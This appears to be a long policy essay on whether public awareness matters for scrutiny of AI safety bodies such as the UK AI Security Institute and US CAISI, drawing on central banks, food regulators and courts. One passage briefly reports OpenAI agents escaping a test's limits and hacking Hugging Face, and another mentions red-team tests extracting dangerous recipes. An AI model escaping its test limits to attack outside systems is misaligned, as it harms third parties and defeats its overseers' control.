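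Obscurity also does little to protect a safety body from political interference. UK AISI has probably been little known throughout its existence, but ministers still narrowed its remit and moved it to another department. The Trump administration renamed the American centre twice. A statute fixing a body's remit and forbidding interference with its results would protect it much better, and legislators would have to debate the body in public to pass one.

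### The danger of false reassurance

Making the institute better known could also make people less careful. The nurse in Leeds who thought that UK AISI licensed AI models felt safer because she had heard of it. If she had never heard of it, she might have assumed that nobody was checking her chatbot and supported a law to change that.

The institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, tried to prevent this misunderstanding in a review of its first year. It wrote that its tests were not "government safety certificates" and that it never endorsed a model as safe. But few people are likely to read that review, and a headline saying that the government has tested a model can easily give the opposite impression.

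Suppose a publicity campaign teaches the institute's name to 20 people who would like testing to be compulsory. Five of them also learn that developers can refuse testing, which gives them a specific complaint to take to their MP. The other 15 assume that the institute can block a dangerous release, so they think they already have what they wanted and may stop asking for it. The campaign has raised awareness among all 20, but it may well have reduced the pressure on Parliament.

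No survey seems to have tested whether people who recognise the institute's name are more likely to overestimate its powers. If they are, name recognition is a bad target for anyone who wants better scrutiny. The argument's fourth premise is also too weak, because to direct their concern usefully, people need to know roughly what the body can do as well as that it exists. The most useful single fact for them to know is probably that developers can refuse the institute's requests.

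### Three versions of the claim

Whether scrutiny depends on public awareness turns on who has to be aware, and of what. The table separates three versions of the claim.

| Version of the claim | What counts against it | Does it survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Most citizens must know the body | Fire alarms, trusted cues and watchful citizens all allow oversight without mass knowledge; a familiar name can also reassure people falsely | No |
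| An attentive minority must know the body | Politicians may anticipate anger that nobody has yet expressed; a narrow minority may neglect other people's concerns | Yes, if the minority is varied and well informed |
| Information must be available to anyone who wants it | Some results have to stay secret; available information may go unread | Yes, but availability is not enough by itself |

Democratic scrutiny does not require most citizens to know about the body. If it did, scrutiny would be impossible for nearly every specialist office in government. Mass awareness might still help by giving politicians a stronger reason to pay attention.

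The case that scrutiny depends on an attentive minority is much stronger, because even theories in which most people don't need to know about a body require someone else to know about it. This includes the theory of latent opinion, since a minister who fears a future scandal fears that someone will uncover it and explain it to voters. The minority can be small. One in a thousand of the UK's roughly 55 million adults would be about 55,000 people, far more than a committee of MPs needs to keep it informed.

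Who these people are matters more than how many there are. If they all worked for AI companies, legislators would hear mainly about the burdens of testing. A mix of journalists, security specialists, consumer groups, trade unions and representatives of minority communities would notice more kinds of failure and give other citizens a choice of advisers to trust. They would also need to know what the body can and cannot do, or they would spread the false reassurance further.

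The claim about available information is the easiest to defend against the objections, partly because it requires the least. Bovens gives an encouraging example from the Netherlands and the UK, where school inspectors put their reports online. There was little evidence that many parents acted on the reports, but head teachers increasingly felt obliged to account for themselves in public. The possibility of someone reading a report can change behaviour even when few people do.

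For AI safety bodies, the information would have to include developers' refusals to give access. In May 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute, citing press reports, wrote that three of the four major developers had failed to give UK AISI the access it had requested before releasing their latest models. The public learned this from journalists because neither UK AISI nor the companies had to announce it. A duty to publish a list of the models UK AISI had asked to test, and the answers it received, would cost very little and would not reveal how to build a weapon.

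Secrecy limits how much more the public can see, but it does not have to hide everything. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that AI companies keep full records of important decisions for an outside supervisor and publish a summary. They also propose that secrecy rules should cover a record's contents but never its existence. A government body could do the same with its tests. A parliamentary committee might read the full findings in private, while the public could at least see that a test had taken place and whether the developer had fixed the faults.

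Published information has no effect if nobody reads it, so it cannot replace an attentive minority. But it makes that minority easier to form, because a journalist or campaigner who becomes interested in AI testing after an incident can find out within an afternoon what the institute requested and whether the request was met.

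## What does experience with other specialist public bodies show?

Researchers have spent years measuring what people know about central banks, food regulators, data-protection authorities and courts. Like AI safety bodies, these institutions do technical work and are led by unelected officials, so the research offers some evidence on whether public knowledge makes a difference.

Most of this research compares knowledge with trust, but trust is a poor measure of scrutiny, because someone who trusts a regulator completely may see no reason to question it. The pollster Ipsos similarly argues in the Food Standards Agency's *Understanding Consumer Trust in the FSA and Food System* that a democracy needs some distrust to hold powerful people to account.

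### Central banks

Van der Cruijsen, Jansen and de Haan (2015) surveyed Dutch households about the European Central Bank, which sets interest rates for the euro area, and found that knowledge of its objectives was "far from perfect". Respondents had little desire to learn more and often did not realise how little they knew. Those who used more information understood the bank better, but they may already have been more interested in it.

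An experiment avoids this problem by randomly assigning the information each person receives. In November 2017 the Bank of England began publishing a plain-English "Visual Summary" of its quarterly Inflation Report alongside the traditional, more technical one. Andrew Haldane, then the Bank's chief economist, and Michael McMahon tested the two on 285 members of the public and a separate group of economics graduate students at Oxford. Both groups found the Visual Summary easier. The students had a better opinion of the Bank after reading it, but the public did not.

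*Enhancing central bank communications with behavioural insights* (Bholat, Broughton and colleagues, 2018) reports a larger experiment with 2,275 UK adults. Each person read one of four summaries and answered five questions about it. Two of the summaries were new. One halved the text of the Visual Summary. The other, called "relatable", used "rising prices" instead of "inflation", addressed the reader as "you" and explained 2% inflation using the price of a £100 basket of goods.

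Another question was how much a friend who spends £100 a week on groceries should budget per week next year. The correct answer was £102 to £103.

| Version | Words | Average correct answers out of five | Correct on groceries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional summary | 879 | 2.02 | 26.5% |
| Visual Summary | 1,069 | About 2.5 | 29.7% |
| Visual Summary with half the text | 535 | About 2.6 | 35.0% |
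| Relatable summary | 407 | 2.85 | 58.3% |

The relatable version raised the average score by 42%. Part of the improvement on groceries may be an artefact, since that version included a worked £100 example. Bholat and colleagues acknowledge that the five main questions were also worded more like the simpler summaries than the traditional one. But 22% of people given the traditional summary quit before the end, compared with 14% of those given the relatable one. If those who quit were the ones who struggled, the experiment understates how much the simpler writing helped.

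Only the relatable version increased trust, and only slightly. Some people with low trust said they were wary of the financial system in general, and a summary of an inflation report could not remove that wariness.

People who read economic news at least once a week scored no better than the others but were more likely to say they had understood. An MP who follows technology news could similarly overrate her grasp of UK AISI's reports. Plain language is not always enough either. McMahon and Naylor (2023) gave people hypothetical central bank reports and found that difficult concepts did more harm than difficult wording. Difficult concepts reduced both understanding and trust, even among people who had studied economics at university.

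In *The 3 E's of Central Bank Communication with the Public*, Haldane, Macaulay and McMahon built a model in which reaching a wider audience with simple messages can help when trust and engagement are low, but can also leave people worse off if a central bank does it badly. A simpler account can also lose something important. The ministers' letter about Mythos was easier to read than UK AISI's post, but it did not mention that the test networks were undefended.

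All these participants also received a summary to read, whereas few people would open the page in ordinary life. Bholat and colleagues paid their participants for correct answers.

MPs question the Bank of England whether or not the public understands monetary policy. The Bank's surveys typically find that fewer than a quarter of people can pick the correct range for current inflation from a short list, yet the Commons Treasury Committee questions the governor several times a year. The governor must also write an open letter to the Chancellor whenever inflation is more than one percentage point away from the 2% target, regardless of how many people have heard of the target.

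People can also judge the Bank without understanding how it works. When inflation rose above 11% in 2022, they saw it in their shopping bills. That year, for the first time in the Bank's attitudes survey, more people were dissatisfied with its performance than satisfied. The Bank later asked Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting.

### A food regulator and its stickers

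The Food Standards Agency (FSA) oversees food safety in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, and its survey is a good model for one about AI safety bodies. *Food and You 2 Annual Report* (Shillitoe, Clifford and Jenkins, 2026) gives the results for 5,898 adults questioned between May and August 2025. Of these, 58% knew something about the FSA, 31% knew only its name and 11% had not heard of it. Most of those who knew something said they knew little. The FSA reported that in the previous round, 50% of respondents knew "a little" about it and 8% knew "a lot".

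The survey invitation named the FSA, which would normally spoil a question about whether people had heard of it. To deal with this, the researchers let respondents answer that they hadn't heard of the FSA until they were contacted, and counted those people among the 11%. However, all the figures depend on what people say they know, and only about a quarter of those invited took part.

Changes in knowledge seem to explain little of why trust in the FSA rose and fell. Trust fell from 78% in the winter of 2022–23 to 69% the following summer, and was back at 79% by summer 2025. The share who knew something about the FSA moved in the same direction but by much less, from 56% to 54% to 58%. Between the survey's first two rounds, in 2020–21, knowledge fell from 57% to 52% while trust rose from 75% to 78%.

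Most of the fall in trust was a shift to neutrality, and outright distrust never exceeded 2%. Ipsos noted that the fall coincided with a general loss of trust in government and heavy media coverage of government misconduct. People were plausibly judging the FSA by the government it belongs to, as American voters may have done with AI testing, though the timing doesn't prove a connection.

The FSA's survey can't show whether people who know the agency trust it more than those who don't, because researchers asked only people with some knowledge of the agency whether they trusted it. The measured level of trust also depends heavily on the survey. The FSA's smaller, more frequent tracker put trust at 61% in October 2024, while Food and You 2 put it at 78% for October 2024 to February 2025. The Food Standards Agency's *Consumer Insights Tracker* (2026) put it between 60% and 64% in spring 2026.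 The gap between the two surveys is larger than any change within Food and You 2, so anyone measuring trust in UK AISI should use the same method throughout.

People who trust the FSA tend to be trusting in general. *Trust in Food and the UK Food System* (Benson, Irdam and colleagues, 2019) sorts the FSA trust scores of 2,241 adults surveyed in 2018 into low, medium and high thirds. Among people with high trust in Parliament, 47% were in the top third.

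In the same year, researchers held two day-long workshops in each of three towns, with 45 people in all, for the Food Standards Agency's *Trust in a changing world* (2018). At first they did not tell participants that the subject was food. Most participants knew little about the FSA but trusted it anyway, based on its name, their generally good experience of food and their idea of what a regulator does. They became more worried when they learned how complicated the food supply is, but trusted the FSA more after learning about its work.

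This is the most direct evidence from the FSA that knowing a regulator can raise trust in it. It is weak, though, because there was no comparison group and FSA staff gave presentations and answered questions at the second round of workshops. Participants may have found it hard to distrust officials who had just spent the day with them. The finding about the agency's name is more relevant to UK AISI. If people fill gaps in their knowledge with a general idea of what regulators do, they will probably assume that an "AI Security Institute" can stop a dangerous product.

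The FSA is less familiar than the hygiene stickers it helps to put in restaurant windows, which rate each business from 0 to 5. Shillitoe and colleagues found that 92% of people had seen the sticker, and 55% had checked a rating in the past year. In Wales, where businesses have had to display their rating by law since 2013, 72% knew at least a bit about the scheme, compared with 61% in England, where display is voluntary. The law probably explains some of the difference, but England's figure was 46% in the winter of 2020–21, so awareness can also rise a lot without a legal requirement.

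Chatbots could carry a similar notice stating whether UK AISI had tested the current version before release. The notice would reach far more people than a technical report, but it would have to make clear that testing does not mean approval.

### Knowing that an authority exists

In March 2019 the European Commission asked more than 27,000 people across the EU whether they had heard of a public authority in their country that protects their rights over personal data. According to *Special Eurobarometer 487a*, 57% had, but only 20% knew which authority it was. The other 37% had heard of such an authority but could not identify it, much as someone might know that a government team tests AI without being able to name it.

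Only 37% had heard of such an authority in 2015. Between the two surveys, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation came into force, companies sent out many emails about privacy, and newspapers exposed the misuse of Facebook data by the consultancy Cambridge Analytica. The effects of these events can't be separated, but after four years and a great deal of publicity, four in five people still couldn't identify the authority.

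### Courts and their admirers

The political scientists James Gibson and Gregory Caldeira found that Americans who knew more about the Supreme Court tended to regard it as more legitimate. In *Citizens, Courts, and Confirmations* (2009), they explain this with positivity theory, which holds that people who pay attention to the Court also see its robes, ceremonies and temple-like building, and learn from these symbols that judges are different from ordinary politicians.

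There are other explanations. People who already respect the Court may choose to read more about it. Or a third factor, such as education or a trusting temperament, may make people more likely both to know about the Court and to support it.

An invented example shows how strongly a third factor can link two things that don't affect each other. Suppose half the population is trusting by temperament. Of these, 60% know an institution and 80% trust it. Of the other half, 20% know it and 40% trust it. Within each half, knowing the institution makes no difference to trust.

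Three-quarters of those who know the institution are then trusting types, so the share of them who trust it is

0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.70.

Only a third of those who don't know it are trusting types, which gives

(1/3) × 0.8 + (2/3) × 0.4 ≈ 0.53.

A pollster would find that trust was 17 points higher among people who knew the institution, even though informing everybody would not raise trust. Researchers can adjust for temperament if they measure it, but they can never be sure they have measured every relevant factor.

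The kind of information also matters. In 2012 Chief Justice John Roberts cast the deciding vote to uphold President Obama's health care law, and some reports claimed that he had done so for political reasons. Dino Christenson and David Glick surveyed the same people before and after the decision and found that exposure to those reports made people see the Court as less legitimate.

### When governments explain themselves

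Experiments also give little reason to expect that transparency will make a government institution popular. Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues (2013) found that its effect on trust in the Netherlands and South Korea was weak and sometimes negative, especially in South Korea. In a later experiment, Grimmelikhuijsen and Albert Meijer found that the effect depended on what people already knew and how inclined they were to trust government.

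Maria Cucciniello, Gregory Porumbescu and Grimmelikhuijsen (2017) reviewed 25 years of research and concluded that transparency was better at increasing participation, improving financial management and reducing corruption than at producing trust, legitimacy or accountability. The result for accountability is a reason not to rely on publication alone.

A result may be negative partly because people started with too high an opinion. The nurse who thinks UK AISI licenses chatbots would probably trust it less once she learned that developers can refuse a test. But her opinion would be more accurate, and she would know better what to ask her MP for. Anyone who judged the institute's openness by its trust ratings would count this as a failure.

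### Known through failure

Some specialist bodies become widely known only when something goes badly wrong. The Minerals Management Service, part of the US Interior Department, oversaw the safety of offshore drilling and also collected the government's income from it. In 2008 the department's inspector general reported that some of the agency's staff had accepted gifts from oil companies. Congress held hearings, but the agency remained intact.

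In April 2010, the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded, killing 11 workers and causing a huge oil spill. Within six weeks, the Interior Secretary had announced that he would break up the agency, and its director had resigned. Congress and a presidential commission both investigated. Specialists had known about the agency's problems for years, but the problems became politically urgent only after the disaster. US CAISI has a milder form of the same conflict, since it tests American models and must also defend American developers against foreign regulation.

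A crisis can also make the public aware that a regulator lacks a power it needs. When the Cambridge Analytica story broke in March 2018, Elizabeth Denham, the UK's Information Commissioner, wanted to search the company's London offices. It took her most of a week to obtain a warrant, while journalists waited outside. Ministers then strengthened the data protection bill already before Parliament, and it became law in May. The timing was fortunate, because a new bill would have taken much longer.

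The closest parallel to AI testing is arguably the British Board of Agrément, a private non-profit body that certifies building products. In 2008 it certified cladding panels made by Arconic, which had withheld poor fire test results. Panels of this type were on Grenfell Tower in London when a fire there killed 72 people in June 2017. In its final report in 2024, the public inquiry found that Arconic had deliberately concealed the danger. It also criticised the board for incompetence and for being too willing to accommodate its customers. Probably few residents of the tower had heard of the board before the fire. The inquiry scrutinised the board thoroughly, but its final report came 16 years after the certificate was issued.

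Public anger after a disaster can fall on bodies that were not responsible for it. According to a column in IPS Journal, the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan led the German government to shut down all its nuclear power stations. A serious accident involving an AI model could likewise lead to demands for restrictions on AI in general in countries whose own testers had done nothing wrong.

These cases do not show that obscurity caused the failures, because a list of famous disasters leaves out the many little-known regulators that do their jobs well and any that fail unnoticed.

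### How far the comparisons carry over

The Bank of England has a legal mandate and a numerical target, and people notice when prices rise. UK AISI has neither a statute nor a target, and people can't tell from daily life whether it tested a model well. So the public cannot judge it by results as it judged the Bank in 2022. The reading experiments are more relevant to UK AISI, because they were about how people take in technical writing, and the same people would be reading about AI. They give good reason to think that a plain summary would help those who read it.

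The governor's open letter is also a model for publishing developers' refusals. Ministers could tell UK AISI to write such a letter each time a developer refuses. This would not require a new law, but a later minister could withdraw the instruction as easily as it was given.

The FSA deals with food, which people eat every day, and its ratings are in restaurant windows across the country. After 25 years, about four in ten people still have never heard of it or know only its name. UK AISI has existed for three years and has no such contact with the public, so it would be very surprising if as many people knew more than its name.

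Data-protection authorities are closer in subject, but they have more contact with individuals, who can complain to them about a company and expect an answer. UK AISI offers nothing similar. Courts are the least useful comparison. They have centuries of ceremony, and people who follow a case can usually see who won and read the reasons. Gibson and Caldeira's theory depends on symbols that no AI safety body has.

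Like the building certifiers, who relied on the manufacturer for information, AI safety bodies rely on the developers whose models they test. But Arconic's panels stayed the same after the board certified them, whereas developers update their models every few months, so a test result goes out of date much sooner.

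## Who has scrutinised the AI bodies so far, and did public awareness matter?

MPs began looking into the UK institute within months of its founding, when few people outside politics and the AI industry could have heard of it. In May 2024 the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee found that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release, despite an agreement at the Bletchley Park summit six months earlier. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, the committee wanted the next government to identify any developer that had refused.

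A new government replied in January 2025, agreeing that AI needed its own legislation and saying it would put the institute on a statutory footing, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). The stated aim was to strengthen voluntary cooperation with developers, so even this law might not have let the institute demand access to a model.

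The law did not come, and by that July a minister was defending reliance on existing regulators instead. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a group of MPs and peers, pointed out that the institute still had no statutory power. ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* reports that the committee wanted a new independent body that could impose sanctions and would be the main place for people to raise concerns about AI.

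Dropping the promise did ministers little political damage. D'Sa's petition for a statutory institute attracted only 39 signatures in six months. More public interest might have made ministers keep the promise, but they may also have dropped it because they worried about upsetting AI companies or the American government, or because they decided that voluntary access was working well enough.

### A meeting that took two months to arrange

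In July 2026, near the end of an inquiry into AI and work, the Commons Business and Trade Committee asked to meet the institute. According to the transcript in the committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), on 8 July seven members questioned three ministers, including the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, in what the chair, Liam Byrne, called the "final panel".

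On 7 September Byrne complained to Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, that the request had gone unconfirmed for almost two months and that the date the institute finally offered fell in the party conference recess, when members would be away (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). He asked for a date when Parliament was sitting and a reply by 15 September, and sent a copy to Narayan.

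It is unclear whether the institute met that deadline or whether the meeting took place. Byrne had asked for a meeting, not necessarily a public hearing, so it could have happened without a transcript.

The institute had some excuse. Britain changed prime minister in July, and the new one broke up the institute's parent department. Dunlop observed in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination* that this left the AI minister with responsibilities split between two departments. At the end of November, the AI Security Institute's website still placed it in the department that no longer existed. Staff could easily have neglected an invitation during such a move.

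The National Cyber Security Centre, another public body, did better that summer. The chair of the Treasury Committee wrote to it about frontier models on 25 June (Treasury Committee, *Correspondence from the Chair to the National Cyber Security Centre*, 2026). Its reply is dated 16 July, three weeks later (Treasury Committee, *Correspondence from the National Cyber Security Centre to the Chair*, 2026). The comparison is slightly unfair to the institute, because answering a letter is easier than arranging a meeting.

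Byrne's committee wanted evidence for its inquiry and already knew that the institute had it, so public awareness wasn't needed at that stage. It could have mattered at the next stage, though. Commons committees can summon witnesses but have no quick way to punish someone who stays away, so they rely heavily on embarrassment. A complaint that the Bank of England's governor had ignored MPs for two months would probably lead the news, but the same complaint about an institute that most people can't name is much less embarrassing.

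Three days before Byrne's letter, Dame Chi Onwurah, who chaired the science committee, had written to Narayan (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She began with a July incident that was already in the news, in which OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. She asked what rules required companies to report such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

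She also asked about Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, who was taking a lobbying job at Anthropic while remaining chair of a public research agency. She told Narayan that she would publish her letter and his reply. Publicity about an incident clearly helped prompt this letter, but her questions were about companies and ministers, not how well the institute was doing its job.

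### From the hearing to a proposed regulator

On 13 October Byrne's committee, which had added "Innovation" and "Science" to its name, questioned executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told* reports that OpenAI's Tom Duff Gordon told MPs the company had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't refuse enough". He offered this as evidence that OpenAI took safety seriously. It may well be, but OpenAI set the test and reported the result itself.

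The committee made much the same point in *Guardrails for growth*, its November report. According to the Society for Computers & Law, developers told MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but they applied different safety thresholds and judged for themselves whether they had met them. Former employees described commercial pressures and contracts that discouraged staff from speaking up.

The committee's proposed regulator could require independent checks of a developer's safety claims, pause risky training, delay or forbid a release, and suspend a service. Ministers would decide how much risk the country should accept, because they answer to Parliament. The institute would supply the technical evidence.

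If the two bodies are kept separate, developers may be franker with testers who can't ban their products, and the testers are under less pressure to find the result that ministers want. But voters would have two obscure bodies to tell apart, and each could blame the other for a bad decision. The committee tried to address this by saying that the public and Parliament should be entitled to know who sets the limits, on what evidence, and who acts when a company exceeds them.

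The report followed a summer of alarming news about AI, so the public was already paying attention to the subject. But the report identified much the same gap that the science committee had noticed in 2024.

### The model that Britain could not test

MPs had also warned that voluntary access was fragile before it visibly failed. On 20 May 2026, according to a transcript on Westminster Brief, a website that carries parliamentary debates, an MP asked whether relying on voluntary commitments through the institute was enough. In reply, the minister described rules on how people use AI and new powers over chatbots. The site also records that in June a minister assured the Lords that the institute was among "only a handful of organisations" with access to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, before their release. That assurance held only as long as Anthropic continued to grant access.

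In September, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. Sir Ed Davey, leader of the Liberal Democrats, raised the report at Prime Minister's Questions on 9 September. Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security and said it could also help keep the country safe. His answer, as quoted in LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*, did not explain why the institute lacked the model. The Cabinet Office said the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the week before, which was relevant to the country's testing in general but not to Anthropic's decision.

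The day's other news may have made it easier for Burnham to avoid the question. One Anthropic researcher had just resigned, warning that AI could kill everyone, and another had publicly put the chance of this at more than 10% within a decade. LBC led with the danger to humanity and first mentioned the withheld model in its third paragraph. Talking generally about humanity's future is easier than discussing which company refused which request, so heavy public interest in AI can distract from scrutiny of the institute.

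The institute then published a letter which, according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express, said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model, Mythos 5.1. This was close to what the science committee had wanted in 2024, a public record of which model the institute could not test and who had withheld it. But the letter came after journalists had already reported the story.

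Further reports that month suggested that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the American government had reviewed them. If so, questioning Anthropic would not have been enough, because part of the decision lay with a foreign government that British MPs cannot summon. Peter Kyle, as technology secretary, had instructed the institute in 2025 to test models "wherever they come from, open or closed" (UK Parliament, *Letter AI Security Institute*), but a minister cannot give such an order to a company in San Francisco.

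On 12 October, 33 days after Davey's question, Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not name them all. Asked about access, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

Journalists differed on how much had been confirmed. LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns* called the announcement a reversal of "the White House ban", following lobbying by Narayan. The Indian Express was more careful, attributing the American request to earlier reports and noting that ministers had never confirmed any wider loss of access. Someone who read only LBC would have taken it as fact that there had been a ban and that the minister had ended it.

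Ministers had not said whether the White House made the request, which models it covered, whether Britain had offered anything in return, or whether the institute ever received Mythos 5.1. Narayan's example, Gemini 4 Argon, comes from Google, so it doesn't show that Anthropic had changed its mind.

This is the best British evidence that attention makes a difference. A newspaper story led to a question to the Prime Minister, and within five weeks the institute had confirmed the main fact and the minister, Narayan, had announced new tests. But the institute wanted access anyway and may have been negotiating for it before the story appeared. Publicity certainly gave Narayan a reason to announce the tests, though it is harder to know whether it helped him get the access.

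The story also did not depend on many people knowing about the institute beforehand. It needed a source who knew that a test was missing, a journalist who understood why that mattered, and a party leader looking for a question to ask.

### The letter that the Prime Minister read aloud

On 30 November Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of other parliamentary committees. He read out parts of a letter that the institute's two directors, de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, had sent him the day before. According to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*, the directors wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models, and concluded that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. Burnham also read out their caveat that they "remain highly uncertain".

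The AI Security Institute's full four-page letter appeared on the government's website at 3.24 that afternoon, so MPs and journalists could check the passages against the rest of it. It is unclear whether the committee had a copy while questioning him.

The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quoted another passage of the letter, which said there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reported that many of the letter's figures came from the developers' own assessments. It also reported the institute's concern that companies were using their most powerful models internally for months before release, and might never release some of them, so governments could learn late what AI can do.

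These last points, about the institute's own limits, are not among the passages LBC quoted Burnham as reading. An MP who had seen them could have asked how the institute was supposed to warn the government about a model it had never tested. The MPs were also questioning the Prime Minister, so they could not ask the directors what would make them less uncertain.

Burnham could have kept the letter private, since officials' advice to British ministers is normally confidential. He chose to publish it, and it supported his plans. He wanted the G20, the group of large economies that Britain chairs in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, and a warning from his own experts strengthened the case. The letter also announced draft voluntary standards for the industry, which suited the government better than the regulator that MPs were demanding. Nothing suggests that the directors wrote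 the letter to please him, but a prime minister has much less reason to publish one that calls his policy inadequate.

Selective publication can give the public the wrong idea of the institute's advice, even if every published letter is complete and accurate. Suppose that the institute writes ten letters to ministers, five supporting their plans and five criticising them, and ministers publish all the supportive letters but only one of the critical ones. Five of the six published letters, or 83%, would then support the government, although the institute's advice was evenly split.

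Publishing all advice immediately would have a drawback, because officials tend to write more cautiously when they expect newspapers to read their letters. A more modest rule would require ministers to publish a list of the dates and subjects of the institute's formal letters, and the letters themselves after a year or two unless they contained secrets. MPs could then at least ask about a letter they hadn't seen.

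Around the time the letter was published, Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and 10 Downing Street said the institute would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the letter, because a cyber-attack had disrupted the work and pensions department only days before. The Budget had also put another £500 million into a package that included AI testing and cyber defences.

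Public concern about AI had certainly come first. Burnham told the committee it was "unbelievable" how quickly the issue's salience had grown since July. The letter probably made more people aware of the institute, but most of what they heard was about the danger of AI.

### Congress and the American centre

In December 2023, a month after the government announced the American institute, senior members of the House Science Committee from both parties wrote to NIST to complain that it planned to fund outside research for the institute without a transparent process for choosing recipients. The public had hardly any interest in the institute at that stage.

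In March 2024 Congress allowed NIST to spend up to $10 million on the US AI Safety Institute. Later that year, the Senate Commerce Committee and the House Science Committee each approved a bill to establish the institute, or a similar centre, in law. Neither passed before that Congress ended. The institute therefore had no statute to protect it when Donald Trump returned to office, and a few senators, including Todd Young, were left to defend it in private.

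Because the body had no statute, the Commerce Department could easily change its name and mission in June 2025. But FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* concluded that its main role was "more or less the same". This may explain why supporters in Congress, such as Young and Representative Jay Obernolte, could accept a new name in their bills. Legislators who cared mostly about testing may have been willing to give up the word "safety".

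Congress also has more power over the centre than British MPs have over UK AISI, because it decides each year how much federal agencies can spend. It could, for example, make some of the centre's funding conditional on publishing test results. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* puts that funding at about $10 million a year, no more than Congress allowed in 2024, although developers have released far more capable models since then.

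To use that power well, members need to know what the centre is doing, and finding out has become harder. Some began asking in August 2026 about its missing reports on particular models. If former officials are right that the administration has asked the centre's staff to report informally to the White House, members may put their questions to NIST when people elsewhere have the answers.

Part of the centre's work was already hard to follow. In 2024 NIST set up a consortium of outside organisations to advise on measuring AI safety, and its membership grew from about 200 to about 280. The consortium was a promising source of well-informed outsiders. But according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*, NIST did not publicly share records of its meetings, goals or accomplishments. In 2026 NIST dropped "safety" from the consortium's name too, and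 gave it six task groups, on subjects including testing, bias, and chemical and biological security.

Outside groups have complained to Congress, but mainly about AI companies rather than the government bodies. On 16 September 2026 a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies wrote to Senate leaders. In the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the coalition argued that neither the public nor lawmakers had any meaningful insight into what the newest models could do, and asked for mandatory independent audits.

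The coalition did not mention US CAISI, whose job is to test those models, or ask why it had stopped publishing results. These groups work on AI policy, so they probably knew about it. They may have wanted a stronger body, or doubted that a centre close to the White House could be independent. Senators who read the letter would have learned that AI needed independent testing, but not that a government tester existed and had stopped publishing. Fire-alarm oversight can miss a public body when the people raising the alarm are focused on the industry it tests.

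Public unease did reach the White House. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* describes the task force, which Trump announced in October, as a response to mounting pressure from lawmakers and even AI executives. The task force has 120 days, until early February 2027, to make recommendations, and its work includes reviewing how companies report security breaches. Its recommendations could give US CAISI a clearer role or move some of CAISI's work elsewhere.

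Trump's order on terminology led to the centre's third name. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* interpreted the order as treating public opposition to AI as a branding problem, and cited a poll in which 79% of Americans thought AI safety was more important than having the most advanced models. If that interpretation is right, public concern about AI indirectly made the government's testers harder to recognise.

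### What outsiders cannot see

Neither country's government publishes all the information needed to judge these bodies. The most basic gap is the terms on which developers provide their models. Outsiders can read that an agreement exists and is voluntary, but they generally cannot see how long testers have with a model, or whether the developer can withdraw it or object to publication.

These details affect how much a test is worth. If testers had a model for three days and found nothing dangerous, that is much less reassuring than the same result after three months.

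Most results are also either private or published without identifying whose model was tested. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reported that the institute had evaluated 22 models without naming them and had published only two detailed evaluations. Testers had made 1.8 million attempts to get round safeguards or carry out forbidden tasks. They had identified more than 62,000 harmful behaviours and found every model vulnerable. These results are useful evidence about the industry, but they can't help a hospital choose the safer of two chatbots.

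The AI Security Institute took two years to publish its first general account of its test results, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The UK government had promised "publicly accountable evaluations" when it founded the institute. It had also said that only governments could run tests related to national security, because these depend on very sensitive knowledge. The two statements are hard to reconcile because the government has the most reason to keep those tests secret.

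Some of the secrecy is clearly justified. A full account of how testers got a recipe for anthrax out of a chatbot would help others do the same. Companies also have a legitimate interest in keeping an unreleased model from their competitors, and might refuse testers access if they could reveal the model's weaknesses before the company had fixed them. British and American freedom of information laws have exemptions for national security, commercial secrets and some policy advice, so even a determined journalist may get little by asking.

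But neither the commercial argument nor the security argument is a good reason to hide that a developer refused a test. The commercial argument weakens once a model is on sale, and the security argument is about what a test found.

A better argument for keeping refusals quiet is that access is voluntary, so a company may stop cooperating if testers embarrass it. Whether publicity would have this effect depends on what the testers publish. Suppose a developer would lose 3 points of reputation if the public heard it had refused a test, and 5 points if the public heard its model had failed one. The developer thinks its model has a 50% chance of failing.

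- If the government publishes failures but not refusals, taking part costs the developer 2.5 points on average and refusing costs nothing, so it refuses.
- If the government publishes both, refusing costs 3 points and taking part still costs 2.5, so it takes part.
- If the government publishes only refusals, taking part costs nothing and the developer has even more reason to cooperate.

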